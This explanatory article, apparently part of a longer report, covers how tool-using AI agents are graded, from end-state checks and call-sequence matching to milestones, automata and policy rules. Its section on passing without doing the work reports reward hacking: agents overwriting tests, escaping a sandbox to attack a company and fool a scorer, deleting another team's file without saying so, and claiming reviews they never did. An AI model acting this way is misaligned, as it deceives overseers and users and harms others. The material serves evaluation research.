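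In their worked example, a customer with a $100 balance wants white running shoes in size 10 that she can afford. If her balance is too low, the agent should add money, always $200 at a time, but not buy anything yet. The catalogue's only running shoes cost $139. The expected final state is a balance of $300 and an empty purchase history, which any sensible approach would produce. The expected behaviour given to the judge is that the agent shouldn't show her any shoes, because all the running shoes cost more than $100. This is more doubtful, because she can afford the $139 pair after the top-up. An agent that showed it to her would arguably have done what she asked, but a judge that followed the scenario literally would fail it.

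The judge's verdicts matched those of human experts more than 90% of the time. The simulated tools invented facts in 1.33% of runs and the simulated customer did so in 0.67%. Both rates rose steadily as the team removed facts from the scenarios, so the method depends on complete scenarios. It also ranked models in the expected order. For example, GPT-5 completed 85.76% of goals at its highest reasoning effort and 80.53% at its lowest. Because the judge may disagree with people in several percent of runs, a five-point gap is informative only if the judge's errors affect both settings about equally.

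Chuang and colleagues use "verifiable" to mean that people can audit the method's structured records. They don't claim that the method establishes the true state. Because a model simulates the tools, testers can't use a run to detect a real tool that reports success but writes the wrong record. The method is most useful while a team is still designing its tools and has no database to compare.

### Passing without doing the work

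An agent can also pass by exploiting the check, satisfying it while violating the task's intent. Researchers call this reward hacking. SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, made this possible by giving agents write access to the files that held its tests. The tests were in a password-protected archive, but anyone can list and overwrite the files in such an archive without the password. Zhu and colleagues showed that an agent could replace each test with a statement that is always true and score 100% without doing any of the jobs. Their demonstration doesn't establish whether agents actually exploit such weaknesses.

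Some agents cheat on ordinary tasks, at very different rates. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The estimates are considerably uncertain, with a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5, so the data don't settle the order of models with similar scores. They do leave little doubt that the highest and lowest rates differ.

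Besides tampering with a scorer, Gray Swan counts it as cheating when an agent reaches a goal in a way that undermines that goal, or crosses a boundary it should have respected. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a build cache that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. A check on free space alone would pass this run. A comparison that included the other team's files would catch it, so a better outcome check could detect some of what Gray Swan counts as cheating.

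The rates depend on the scenarios and the instructions, so an evaluator can't subtract 4.1% from a model's score on another benchmark to correct for cheating. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, measured cheating under other conditions, in a study of six frontier models and 20,111 agents working in groups. When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Hidden tests would make it harder for agents to pass by fitting their work to the visible tests, and keeping runs separate would stop agents from copying each other's cheats.

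In other cases the agent leaves the tests alone but solves the task with information that it wasn't meant to have and that wouldn't be available in the realistic setting. NIST, the US standards agency, calls this solution contamination. It gives an example from SWE-bench Verified, where a pass on such a run is weak evidence that the agent could have written the code unaided. Faisal recounts a more extreme case from July 2026, in which OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their offline environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the benchmark's automatic scorer.

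Cheating is hard to count. NIST searched transcripts with an automated tool and had people confirm each case, but warned that the tool could have missed some. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants shortcuts in Terminal-Bench tasks so that code can detect when an agent uses one, without human readers or an LLM judge. The code can still miss an agent that uses a shortcut nobody planted.

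### Correct work that fails

When an agent fails a task, the fault may lie in the task or the grader. For example, Claude Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench rose from 42% to 95% after changes to the evaluation. Anthropic had found a grader that required more decimal places than necessary, ambiguous task descriptions, and tasks with random results that nobody could reproduce exactly. It also moved the model to a less restrictive scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools. Anthropic reports only the combined effect, so the 53-point gain doesn't measure how many correct answers the grader had rejected. Some of the gain may have come from tasks that the model could complete only with the new scaffold.

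Grading can also contradict the instructions or depend on details they omit. In some of METR's tasks, the agent was told to optimise a program until it reached a stated score, but the grader required it to exceed that score. Models that stopped at the target, as instructed, failed, while models that continued past it did better. A fault like this lowers scores and changes which model looks best. In Terminal-Bench, some tasks asked for a script without saying where to save it, but the tests checked one particular location.

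Anthropic suggests two ways to find such faults. One is to write a reference solution for each task and confirm that it passes every grader, which proves that the task can be passed. The other is to look closely at any task that a strong model never passes. Anthropic says that with current models, zero successes in 100 attempts usually means the task is broken.

Neither method is certain to catch a wrong answer key. If the author misunderstood the policy, the reference solution contains the same mistake as the key and passes. Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* keeps 26 of the original 50 airline tasks. Its maintainers removed tasks that had wrong passenger details or the wrong type of data in the answer key, had ambiguous descriptions, or had become impossible because they referred to past dates. They also removed tasks whose keys contradicted the policy, such as keys that included forbidden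 flight cancellations or compensation certificates issued without the required preconditions.

A key that contradicts the policy does more damage than a typing error, because the more reliably an agent follows the policy, the worse it does on such tasks. If the key requires a forbidden cancellation, an agent that correctly refuses gets a false fail, and an agent that breaks the rule gets a false pass. Scores on the full set of 50 tasks, including the 35% for GPT-4o and the 38% for the silent agent, therefore include verdicts from faulty keys. But the cleaning didn't target the silent agent's advantage, because an agent that says nothing can still pass a task whose key correctly requires a refusal.

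### What no end state can show

Even if the answer key is right, the comparison covers every record and nobody has tampered with the grader, the check is limited to the state at the end of the run. A more exact comparison can't distinguish the orderly refund from the unverified one, because both runs end with the same records.

A different task can sometimes expose an agent that skips the identity check. If the caller is an impostor, the correct end state has no refund, but an agent that skips verification will issue one. This works only for rules where skipping the step can change the result, and the evaluator has to think of the task beforehand.

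The same problem arises when the work consists of reading. NolanSmyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, asked 12 coding agents to review collections of files and then compared each report with the trajectory. In two-thirds of runs, the agent left some files unopened, and in about four out of five of those runs it didn't tell the user. Agents missed planted defects almost twice as often in runs with these misleading reports as in runs where they opened every file. Checking the report for the planted defects would therefore catch some of these runs. But an agent that skipped only files without defects would pass, although the user would wrongly believe it had reviewed everything.

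Reading data improperly leaves even less evidence, unless the agent mentions what it saw. Even then, a check for required facts won't catch the disclosure. τ-bench's r_output, for example, tests only whether certain text is present in the agent's messages. The agent that got a full score by sending a customer the entire database had also disclosed every other customer's records.

Checks on the final result also miss changes that the agent later reverses, even though these can do lasting harm outside a simulation. If an agent cancels an order for a lamp by mistake and then restores it, a real warehouse may already have sold its last one to someone else.

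An evaluator could keep some of this evidence by having the environment log every access and change, and treating the log as part of the end state. Anthropic's sketch of a coding evaluation does something similar on a small scale by checking that a security log contains an entry for a blocked login. But a complete log is largely a record of the agent's tool calls, and to grade it the evaluator has to decide which calls the agent should have made and in what order.

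## How are tool calls and their order checked?

Most tool-sequence checks use a reference, the list of calls that the task's author expects. Sometimes the calls are the best evidence available, as when a user asks for the current weather. That request changes no database, and the right answer will be different in an hour. For requests like this, *Beyond Perfect APIs* (2026), a benchmark of agents working with complicated and unreliable tools, scores whether the agent correctly made the calls that serve the request.

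When comparing a run with the reference, the evaluator has to decide whether the order of calls matters, whether to allow extra calls, and which arguments must match.

### From an exact sequence to a single rule

Exact matching, the strictest choice, requires the agent to make the reference calls in the reference order and no others. In-order matching requires the same calls in the same order but allows other calls in between. Any-order matching requires only that every reference call appear somewhere in the run.

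In the refund example, the reference is `verify_identity`, `get_order`, `issue_refund`, `send_confirmation`. Suppose the agent instead calls `get_order`, `verify_identity`, `search_faq`, `issue_refund`, `send_confirmation`. Exact matching fails this run at the first call. In-order matching allows the extra `search_faq` call but still fails the run, because the agent read the order before it verified the customer. Any-order matching passes it because all four reference calls are there.

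A grader can also give partial credit. Precision is the share of the agent's calls that match a reference call, and recall is the share of the reference calls that the agent made. Arora, Avaiya and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Spine for LLMs and Agentic Systems*, define them for AuditKIT, their evaluation library, as

precision = |M| / |C(P)|  and  recall = |M| / |C(R)|

C(P) contains the calls in the run, C(R) contains the calls in the reference, and M is the set of matched pairs, in which each call appears at most once. The run above has a recall of 4/4. Its precision is 4/5 because no call in the reference matches the help search. Many tools report the harmonic mean of precision and recall, called F1, which is 0.89 here.

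An evaluator can test a single rule about the order of tool calls instead of comparing whole sequences. The run passes the rule that identity must be checked before a refund is issued, but fails the rule that it must be checked before any order is read. The first rule is enough for the policy in this example, which restricts only refunds, but a shop that treats order histories as private might need the second.

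Two more runs show how much these choices matter. In the "late check" run, the agent calls `get_order`, `issue_refund`, `verify_identity` and then `send_confirmation`. In the "double refund" run, it calls `verify_identity`, `get_order`, `issue_refund`, `issue_refund` again and then `send_confirmation`.

| Check | Harmless detour | Late check | Double refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact sequence | fail | fail | fail |
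| In order, extras allowed | fail | fail | pass |
| Any order, extras allowed | pass | pass | pass |
| Precision | 4/5 | 4/4 | 4/5 |
| Recall | 4/4 | 4/4 | 4/4 |
| Identity before refund | pass | fail | pass |
| Identity before any order is read | fail | fail | pass |

The late check gets perfect precision and recall, although the agent paid out the money before finding out who was asking for it. The detour scores lower, although it broke no rule. The detour and the double refund have identical precision and recall, but the extra call in the detour is a harmless search, while the extra call in the double refund costs the shop $60. Allowing extra read calls and forbidding extra write calls is therefore safer than treating all extra calls alike. An outcome check would also catch the double refund, but it would miss the ordering error in the late check.

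The order of calls in a log can be misleading when an agent sends several at once. If the agent requests `verify_identity` and `issue_refund` in the same turn, the log may list the identity check first, but the agent decided on the refund before it saw the result. AuditKIT's references therefore group calls into turns. A reference can state that two calls are independent and belong together, while a third needs their results. AuditKIT scores whether the agent sent independent calls together and whether it wrongly sent dependent calls together. Sending dependent calls together is usually the worse mistake. An agent that makes independent calls one at a time may be slow, but as Arora and colleagues point out, it can still do the task correctly.

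### Which arguments have to match

AuditKIT has three settings for comparing arguments. The exact setting requires the arguments in the agent's call to be the same as those in the reference. The subset setting requires every argument in the reference to appear in the agent's call but allows extra ones. The name setting ignores arguments. If the reference refund has an order number and an amount of $60, the subset setting accepts a call that also includes a note saying "lamp arrived broken", while the exact setting rejects it. The name setting would accept a $600 refund on another customer's order.

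*VAKRA* (Naik, Murthi and colleagues, 2026), an IBM benchmark of questions about business data and documents, shows how much a name-only check can miss. On questions that need a single call, GPT-5.5 chose the right tool in 92.8% of runs, but chose the right tool with the right arguments in only 81.8%. It also gave a correct answer supported by the tool's response in 70.4%. A name-only check would therefore have passed about 11% of runs despite wrong arguments. A full check of the call would have rejected those runs, but still passed about 11% of runs in which the final answer was wrong or unsupported.

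Exact equality also rejects harmless variation, such as "Boston" in place of "Boston, MA". To allow for this, the evaluator can list several accepted values for each argument. A list can't cover every acceptable wording of free text, such as the body of an email, so free text needs a looser comparison or a separate check.

Loose argument rules also mean that one call may match several reference calls. Suppose the reference has one help search on any topic and another on refunds, and the agent searches for refunds and then for shipping. A greedy grader pairs each call with the first reference call that fits. It pairs the refund search with the "any topic" entry, so the shipping search can't match the remaining refund entry, and the grader reports a recall of 1/2. AuditKIT searches for the one-to-one pairing with the most matches, which gives the correct 2/2. Arora and colleagues found greedy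 pairing in the scoring code of three widely used tools, including the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard.

### Single calls and longer conversations

*The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, by Patil, Mao and colleagues, describes a long-running public benchmark of tool use and a method that checks a call without running it. The grader parses the call into a tree containing the function, the parameters and their values, then compares these with what the task allows. The method doesn't need a working version of each function, so it can cover thousands of them.

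This suits single requests. If a user asks for tomorrow's weather in Boston in Celsius and only one available function gives forecasts, there is essentially one right call. In longer conversations, the benchmark runs the calls and checks the state. The *bfcl v3* documentation for EvalScope, a separate tool that runs the benchmark, describes a comparison at the end of each turn.

Matching calls alone is not enough, because agents can reach the same correct result through different calls. Asked to move a file, one agent might list the folder first while another moves the file directly. Matching every call would force the evaluator to accept only one of these sequences or list every harmless variation at every turn. Comparing states after each turn avoids this and also catches errors that a later turn undoes.

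State comparison can't grade a turn in which the user only asks for information, so the benchmark has a second check. *CORE* (Michelakis, Hadjiyiannis and Stamoulis, 2025) describes it as testing whether the run contains the minimal sequence of calls needed to produce the response. A run has to pass both checks at every turn. The benchmark therefore still matches calls in longer tasks, but only the necessary ones, so an extra lookup doesn't make a run fail.

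Even for short tasks, the choice between all-or-nothing and partial credit changes the score. Arora and colleagues ran a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 100 of the leaderboard's questions that require several independent calls, often to different tools. The model produced the complete set of correct calls for 80% of the questions, but its average F1, which gives partial credit, was 0.905. F1 helps a developer who wants to know how close the model came, but the all-or-nothing score is more relevant to a user who asked for three bookings and got two.

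### Why strict matching rejects good runs

Exact matching accepts only the reference sequence for the refund task, but other sequences are also correct. `verify_identity` and `get_order` can come in either order before the refund, so the four calls can be arranged in two ways. If the agent may also search the help pages once, at any point, there are ten more correct sequences, for a total of twelve. The number grows quickly with the length of the task, since five independent lookups alone can come in 120 orders.

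An agent may also use different tools, or get an error and correct itself. A reference written from one successful run doesn't cover these cases. In *Beyond the Final Answer*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) observed this problem in GTA, a benchmark that has one reference trajectory per request although many requests have several valid ones. They consider it too much work to write down every valid trajectory.

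Software developers had this argument long before AI agents existed. A test can check a program's result, or it can replace the components that the program uses with stand-ins, known as mock objects, and check which calls the program makes to them. Some developers object that checking calls ties the test to one implementation. Suppose a programmer rewrites a function to fetch ten records in one request instead of ten. The function returns the same result, but a test that checks for ten requests now fails, and someone has to fix it even though the program works.

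The objection is stronger for agents, because an agent may make different calls every time it runs, while a conventional program usually changes its calls only when someone edits it. Anthropic and Google both advise against requiring a fixed sequence. But the objection doesn't apply when the call itself is what matters. If a program must charge a card exactly once, counting the charges checks its result.

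There seems to be no established figure for how often strict matching rejects good runs. Critics mostly show that other valid paths exist, without measuring how often agents take them. Measuring the false-fail rate would require people to judge a sample of runs without seeing the reference. If they accepted 100 runs and exact matching rejected 40 of those, the false-fail rate would be 40%. That figure would apply only to that mix of tasks and agents. The rate could range from near zero for tasks that need one call to near 100% for tasks that need fifty.

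### Listing the acceptable paths

Graders can reduce false fails by accepting more than one reference. In AuditKIT, a test can list several complete routes, and the grader scores the run against the one that fits it best. All of the run's scores use that route, so precision can't come from one route and recall from another. Because the grader picks the route after seeing the run, the scores are optimistic. Arora and colleagues treat them as diagnostic and don't accept a good match as evidence that the agent completed the task.

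A program can also generate the routes. For *Multi-Mission Tool Bench* (2025), people identified which tools depend on the results of others, and an algorithm then produced every order of calls consistent with those dependencies. One task is to make a presentation about popular films using four tools, which create the presentation, fetch a ranking, gather details about the films, and turn the details into slides. The algorithm found five routes of three or four calls. During grading, each call rules out the routes it doesn't match. This handles differences in order well, but a harmless extra lookup can still rule out every route unless the author has included it.

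### Milestones and minefields

It is often easier to specify a few events that matter than to list whole paths. Lu, Holleis and colleagues (2024), in *TOOLSANDBOX*, a benchmark from Apple, call these events milestones and arrange them in a graph that shows which must come before which. In one task, the user wants to send a text message, but the phone's cellular service is off. There are four milestones:

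1. The settings database shows that cellular service is on.
2. The agent calls `search_contacts` with the right arguments, before or after the first milestone.
3. The agent calls `send_message` with the right arguments, after both of those.
4. The message database contains a message with exactly the right phone number and approximately the right text.

The agent may try to send the message first, get a connection error, turn the service on and try again. The failed attempt doesn't lower the score, because the grader uses the best way to match milestones to turns in the order the graph requires. Each match has a similarity between 0 and 1, and the score is the average over the milestones.

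A minefield is an event that must not happen. In another task, the user wants to know how far away a date is, but the agent has no tool that gives the current time. It should say that it can't answer. Calling `timestamp_diff`, which computes the difference between two times, is a minefield, because the agent could only have made up one of the arguments. The complete score is

score = score_M+ × I(score_M− = 0)

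where score_M+ is the average for the milestones, score_M− is the corresponding score for the minefields, and I is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Any match with a minefield therefore reduces the score for the whole run to zero.

The multiplication matters because an average can stay high even when the agent skips an essential step. If the refund task had four milestones and the agent skipped only the identity check, the run could still score 0.75. That may be reasonable partial credit when the agent forgets a confirmation email, but it is far too high for an unverified refund. Designers who use milestones for such tasks need to decide which omissions should fail the run outright.

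Milestones can also be as rigid as a reference sequence. In the text-message task, the first and last milestones describe the state of the phone, so the agent can reach that state in any way. The other two require calls to particular tools, so an agent that found the right number some other way would lose credit for not calling `search_contacts`.

Writing the scenarios takes expert work. Two specialists at Apple created 1,032 of them. One wrote the scenarios, and the other played the agent to validate the milestones and minefields. An agent can also score low because of mistakes by the language model that plays the user, which occurred in about 8% of runs in tests with three different agents.

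τ-bench's grader compares databases, not tool calls, so the agent can even reorder write calls that don't affect one another. Lu and colleagues contrast their method with τ-bench, which they misleadingly describe as requiring the agent's actions to match one predetermined sequence.

### Automata of acceptable paths

Michelakis and colleagues represent each task as a finite automaton, which is a set of states and a list of the actions allowed in each. An allowed call either moves the task forward to a new state, which counts as progress, or leaves the state unchanged, as most read calls do. A call that isn't allowed in the current state counts as harmful. The same call can therefore be harmful or acceptable depending on when the agent makes it. For example, a bank transfer is harmful before authorisation but acceptable afterwards.

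To score a run, the grader first removes the calls that leave the state unchanged. It keeps the progress calls and the harmful ones, and compares what is left with the "golden" paths, which contain only progress calls. The main score, path correctness, uses the Levenshtein distance (LD), the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence into another:

PC = 1 − 2·LD / (|x| + |y| + LD)

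Here |x| and |y| are the lengths of the shortened run and the golden path. If there are several golden paths, the grader uses the one with the highest score.

Suppose the automaton for the refund task requires the identity check, the refund and the confirmation, in that order, and allows order lookups and help searches at any time. For the harmless detour, the grader removes the order lookup and the help search, and the remaining calls match the golden path exactly, so PC is 1. For a run that skips the identity check, only the refund and the confirmation remain. One insertion turns them into the golden path, so PC is 1 − 2/(2 + 3 + 1), or about 0.67. Yet both remaining calls are harmful, because the automaton allows neither before the identity check.

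A score of 0.67 is too high for such a run, which is one reason to report other measures alongside it. CORE has four: one gives credit for the right order, one is the share of the remaining calls that are harmful (100% in this run), one penalises early harmful calls more than late ones, and one measures efficiency. The identity check also has to count as progress in the automaton, although it changes no data. Otherwise, the grader would remove it like any other read call, and no score would show whether the agent had made it.

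Michelakis and colleagues tested eight small models in simulated settings such as a farm robot, a smart home and a compliance office. They compared CORE with the state and response checks of the Berkeley leaderboard. In simple data tasks, the methods largely agreed. In the compliance tasks, every run passed the state check, but average path correctness was only 0.41. In one task, the agent had to check whether a rule was in the terms of service and enforce it only if it was. The agent enforced the rule without checking, but the final state was right because the rule happened to be there.

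That example is a real agent error. The gap as a whole is harder to interpret, because a path score can be low either because the agent did something wrong or because the automaton left out an acceptable path. People wrote and verified an automaton for every prompt, which makes such omissions less likely, but the comparison includes no independent judgment of each run that would tell the two causes apart.

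The efficiency measure can give a shorter run a lower score than a longer one. It takes the longest golden path that is no longer than the agent's run and divides that path's length by the number of calls the agent made. If a task has golden paths of three and six calls, an agent that makes six calls scores 6/6, but an agent that makes five scores 3/5. *DetourBench* (2026) avoids this by searching every possible state of a small environment to find the minimum number of actions. This search proves that no shorter path exists, whereas a path written by a person only shows that a route is acceptable. However, exhaustive search works only in environments that are small and fixed enough.

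### Comparing what the tools returned

When calls are meant to gather information, the evaluator can compare the information they return. Two agents might find a customer's total spending through different tools, one by fetching the total and the other by fetching each payment. VAKRA is designed to accept such alternatives. It reruns the agent's calls on its own copy of the tools and compares the set of responses with the information that the reference calls return.

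Grading has three stages, and a run that fails one doesn't reach the next. In the first, code checks whether the agent's responses contain all the required information. If the result is unclear, for instance because the format differs, an LLM judge decides. In the second, a judge checks whether the final answer is correct and whether the tool responses support it. In the third, for tasks with a policy on which sources the agent may use, code checks that the agent consulted no forbidden source.

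The stages show where a run first went wrong, which a single score can't do. But a run that fails the first stage and also uses a forbidden source counts only as a retrieval failure. An evaluator who wants to measure how often agents break the policy should therefore apply the third stage to every run.

The first stage requires only that the tool responses contain the right information, so an agent that read every record in the database would pass. But an agent that gives the right answer from memory fails, even if the user only wanted the fact.

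The method requires tool calls that can be rerun safely and give the same results. Naik and colleagues can rerun calls this way because their tools query fixed local databases. Repeating a write call such as `issue_refund` would pay the customer twice, so an evaluator would first have to restore the starting state.

### Judging a run without a reference

Some methods, such as TRACE by Kim and colleagues, don't need an expected path. In TRACE, an LLM judge works from an "evidence bank" that lists each tool call with its input and output. The judge assesses whether each of the agent's thoughts follows from the evidence so far, whether the agent adapts sensibly when a tool fails, and how much of the evidence the agent needed. To measure this last quality, the judge picks out the smallest set of evidence that supports the final answer. Efficiency is the size of that set divided by the size of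 the whole bank, so it is 0.75 if three out of four calls were necessary.

To test TRACE, Kim and colleagues took valid trajectories from existing benchmarks and inserted unnecessary steps, unsupported thoughts and failed tools. On the set built from GTA, Claude Sonnet 4 labelled steps as necessary or unnecessary with 94.6% accuracy when it used the evidence bank, and 86.1% when it read the whole trajectory without one. On a second set, the evidence bank made almost no difference for the same model (85.8% with it and 86.1% without). The researchers planted the faults in both sets, and planted faults may be easier to recognise than those that agents make on their own.

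TRACE is better suited to answering questions than to tasks governed by a policy. An identity check isn't evidence for the statement "your refund has been issued", so a judge looking for the minimum evidence could classify the check as waste. An agent that skipped the check would then appear more efficient than one that followed the policy.

*Prefix Executability* (Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses code instead of a judge to test whether each call could run when the agent made it: whether the tool existed, the arguments had the right form, any earlier results it relied on were available, and the environment was in the required state. Any sequence that meets these conditions gets full credit, and the first call that fails one marks where the run went wrong.

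Checking tool calls can rank agents differently from checking final results. Rezaeian and colleagues compared four ways of organising the agent on 200 ToolSandbox tasks with GPT-5.4. Agents that followed an unverified plan had the highest final success rate, 69%, but only 48% of their runs were free of invalid calls. When a second model call checked the plan first, 94% of runs had no invalid calls.

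An invalid call isn't always a mistake. In the text-message task, the agent may learn that cellular service is off only by trying to send the message. ToolSandbox doesn't penalise the attempt, while this method records it as the first error. A forbidden call can also run, such as a refund issued without verifying the customer's identity when the refund tool doesn't enforce that rule.

### Calls from inside a program

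Some agents now write short programs that call tools, instead of requesting calls one at a time. A single program can loop over hundreds of records, filter them and return only the result to the model. In *I-PTC*, Mao, Cao and colleagues (2026) built a version in which variables persist from one program to the next, and tested it on 240 tasks such as scheduling meetings and finding the cheapest groceries. In the main set of 100 tasks, the average task took about 88 tool calls, and a tenth took around 200 or more.

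A reference sequence is of little use at this scale, because two programs that loop over the same restaurants in a different order make different sequences of calls but reach the same answer. The graders that Mao and colleagues wrote therefore ignore the agent's code and call sequence. They check the final answer and, where the task changes data, the end state. Some compare the answer with stored values, and others recompute the right answer from the task's starting data.

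Variables that persist between turns create another problem for call matching. In tasks with a follow-up question, agents that kept their variables averaged 4 to 8 calls in the second turn, while agents that started afresh averaged 27 to 31. A check that required the agent to fetch the records again would fail an agent that still had them stored.

Counting calls is also a poor measure of efficiency here. GPT-5.4 made about 31 calls per task when it requested them one at a time and 83 when it wrote programs without persistent variables. But it made fewer calls the first way because it ended tasks early, and it solved only 19% of them, compared with 72% the second way.

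An evaluator can still check the calls that matter. Each call reaches the tool whether the agent requested it directly or from inside a loop, so the environment can log its arguments, result and time. The evaluator can use that log to test a rule such as "verify identity before issuing a refund", however the agent wrote its program, as long as the log also shows that the identity check succeeded and was for the customer who received the money.

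## How can a written policy be turned into checks?

A company's policy can be more than a hundred pages long. To grade an agent's run against it, an evaluator has to split the policy into separate rules, such as "Verify the customer's identity before issuing a refund", and decide what evidence would show that the agent broke each one.

### Six kinds of rule

Suppose the lamp shop writes a fuller policy, and its agent now has a `delete_account` tool that only human staff may use. The table gives one rule of each kind and a check for it. In the checks, `r` is any refund that went through, `v` is any identity check, `customer` is the person in the conversation, and `owner` looks up who placed an order.

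| Kind of rule | Rule in the shop's policy | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited call | Never delete an account | `count(delete_account) == 0` |
| Limit on arguments | Refund at most $100 | For each order, `sum(r.amount) <= 100` |
| Step required before a write call | Verify the customer's identity before a refund | For each `r`, some `v` has `v.result == "match"`, `v.customer == owner(r.order)` and `v.returned < r.requested` |
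| Limit on reading | Open only the customer's own orders | For each `get_order` call `g`, `owner(g.order) == customer` |
| Duty to tell the user something | Tell the customer the amount of the refund | For each `r`, a later message contains `r.amount` |
| Rule that needs judgement | Refund an order older than 30 days only for a good reason | For each `r`, `age(r.order) <= 30 or good_reason(r)` |

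A rule that prohibits a call is the easiest to check, because the log either contains the call or doesn't. The evaluator still has to decide whether a call that the tool blocked counts as a violation. It usually should, since the agent might try the same call with a less strict tool.

The refund limit of "at most $100" could apply to each call, each order or each customer. If the check examined one call at a time, an agent could pay out $150 on one order as two refunds of $75, so the check in the table adds up the refunds on each order.

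An agent fails the identity rule if it requests the refund before the result of the identity check comes back, so an agent that sends both calls together fails.

To check the limit on reading, the grader needs the trajectory, which shows the orders the agent opened, and the database, which shows who owns them. VAKRA's rules on which sources an agent may consult also limit reading.

The check that the agent told the customer the amount is the weakest of the five that code can apply. After a $60 refund, the message "we'll email you within 60 minutes" would pass.

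### "Only for a good reason"

Code can calculate the age of an order, but nobody has written exact rules for what counts as a `good_reason`. An electric shock from a lamp is a good reason for a late refund, and boredom with its colour probably isn't. The case of a customer who spent the 30 days in hospital is harder to classify.

The shop could replace the phrase with a list of accepted reasons. This makes the check easier but changes the policy, because the agent would have to reject any good reason that isn't on the list. An LLM judge could instead decide whether the reason was good, while code checks everything else. The shop could also require a manager's approval for late refunds. A person would still make the judgement, but the evaluator would only have to check that the approval came before the refund.

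The airline policy in τ²-bench uses a list. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, translated it into Datalog, a logic language in which rules derive new facts from known ones. They built their system to block actions, but an evaluator could apply the same kind of rule to a recorded run. In simplified form, their conditions for cancelling reservation x are:

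`allowed(x) = business(x) or airline_cancelled(x) or age(x) < 24h or (insured(x) and covered_reason(x))`

Most of this depends only on the booking, but `covered_reason`, which includes health and bad weather, depends on what the customer says. In one type of task, a customer who booked by accident tries calling it a "change of plans" instead. The grader therefore has to interpret the conversation, even though the list of reasons is fixed.

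A formal rule can also be weaker than the sentence it came from. The airline's agent needs explicit confirmation from the customer before it changes a booking. The Datalog version accepts a confirmation from anywhere earlier in the conversation and doesn't tie it to a particular reservation. If a customer agreed to one change, the check could therefore pass for another change that the agent never mentioned.

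### Separate tests for policy, grounding and order

*AgentTrustCI* (Gupta, 2026) applies three tests to a recorded run. The policy test checks for prohibited calls and for arguments that break set limits. For example, a support agent may search tickets but may not set the parameter `includePrivateNotes`. The trajectory test checks that steps follow the required order and that none are forbidden or repeated. The grounding test compares the final answer with what the tools returned. This enforces the rule that an agent must not make things up, which many policies assume without stating.

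One case shows why the tests are separate. A user asks for details of a product, SKU-42, and the case permits only a direct call to `catalog.get`. The agent calls `catalog.search` first. Both tools are on the allowed list and the tool results support the answer, so the run passes the policy and grounding tests but fails the trajectory test. Gupta lets the workflow's owner decide whether the extra search is acceptable. An owner might forbid it because each search costs money. Without such a reason, the owner should choose AgentTrustCI's looser setting, in-order matching.

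The grounding test only matches text. It extracts identifiers, quotations and numbers of two or more digits from the answer and searches for them in the tool results. An invented claim can pass if it contains none of these, and so can a real ticket number attached to the wrong customer. A refusal can fail if it names the field the agent is withholding.

The three tests together gave the right verdict on all 55 synthetic cases, while each test alone was right on 35. Gupta designed the cases to produce this pattern by including, for each test, ten faults that only that test could detect. The result shows that the code works as intended, but it doesn't estimate error rates on real agents, since no live agent was tested. AgentTrustCI stops at the first failure, so a team that wants to count violations of each kind has to run the tests separately.

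### What the agent was entitled to know

Limits on what an agent may read are more complicated when they depend on a person's role and the date. *GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) calls an answer "state-invalid correct" if it is right but the agent used evidence it could not properly have accessed. Suppose an agent is asked whether Morgan, an employee, could have known by March 5 that a client was likely to leave. If the agent says yes because of a report from March 12, it has used information that was not available by March 5.

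GroundEval checks an agent's runs against a contract, a file that lists the records each role may open, the cut-off date and the evidence the agent must consult. If a question is about whether something exists, such as an incident report, the agent must search the places where the report would be before answering no. For questions about causes, the agent must find linked records of both the cause and the effect.

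The score combines the answer with the trajectory:

S = (w_a × S_answer + w_t × S_traj) × (1 − v)²

Here v is the rate at which the agent's tool calls broke access or time limits. The weights w_a and w_t are 0.3 and 0.7 for questions about absence, 0.4 and 0.6 for questions about what someone could have known, and 0.5 each for questions about causes.

In one of Flynt's three worked examples, an agent said that a page didn't exist without ever opening it, although the page was among the eleven records it should have checked. The agent scored 0 for the answer and 0.273 for the trajectory, for a total of 0.7 × 0.273, or 0.191. Two LLM judges that saw only the question and the response gave it 0.85 and 0.9, which suggests that a plausible explanation is weak evidence of a correct answer. A simple comparison with the answer key would also have failed the runs in all three examples, so they don't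 show how often agents reach right answers from improper evidence.

The multiplier penalizes violations of strict rules lightly. If one call in 20 opens a forbidden record, the run keeps about 90% of its score. Failing the run would be safer for a privacy rule.

Another example shows how a contract can change the meaning of a question. The agent was asked whether Patty, who works in human resources, could have known about a design discussion between two colleagues. Under the contract, the answer was no, because Patty's role has no access to meeting transcripts. The agent answered yes because it found that Patty had attended a meeting with both colleagues. Its evidence was weak, since the discussion may have taken place at a different meeting, and it had opened transcripts that Patty wasn't allowed to read. But people who attend a meeting usually know what happened there, and Flynt treats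 attendance as irrelevant. Access by role is therefore a poor way to define what a person could have known, though it is a sensible limit on which records to open.

### Long handbooks

*HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) tests agents against policies of realistic length. Each of the 65 tasks puts the agent in a fictional company with files, email, chat and other services, and gives it a handbook of 20 to 124 pages. The requests are short, such as dealing with the day's unread emails according to the handbook. Experts wrote ten base handbooks, and every task changes details such as deadlines, spending limits or who may approve something, so an agent can't rely on a version it has seen before.

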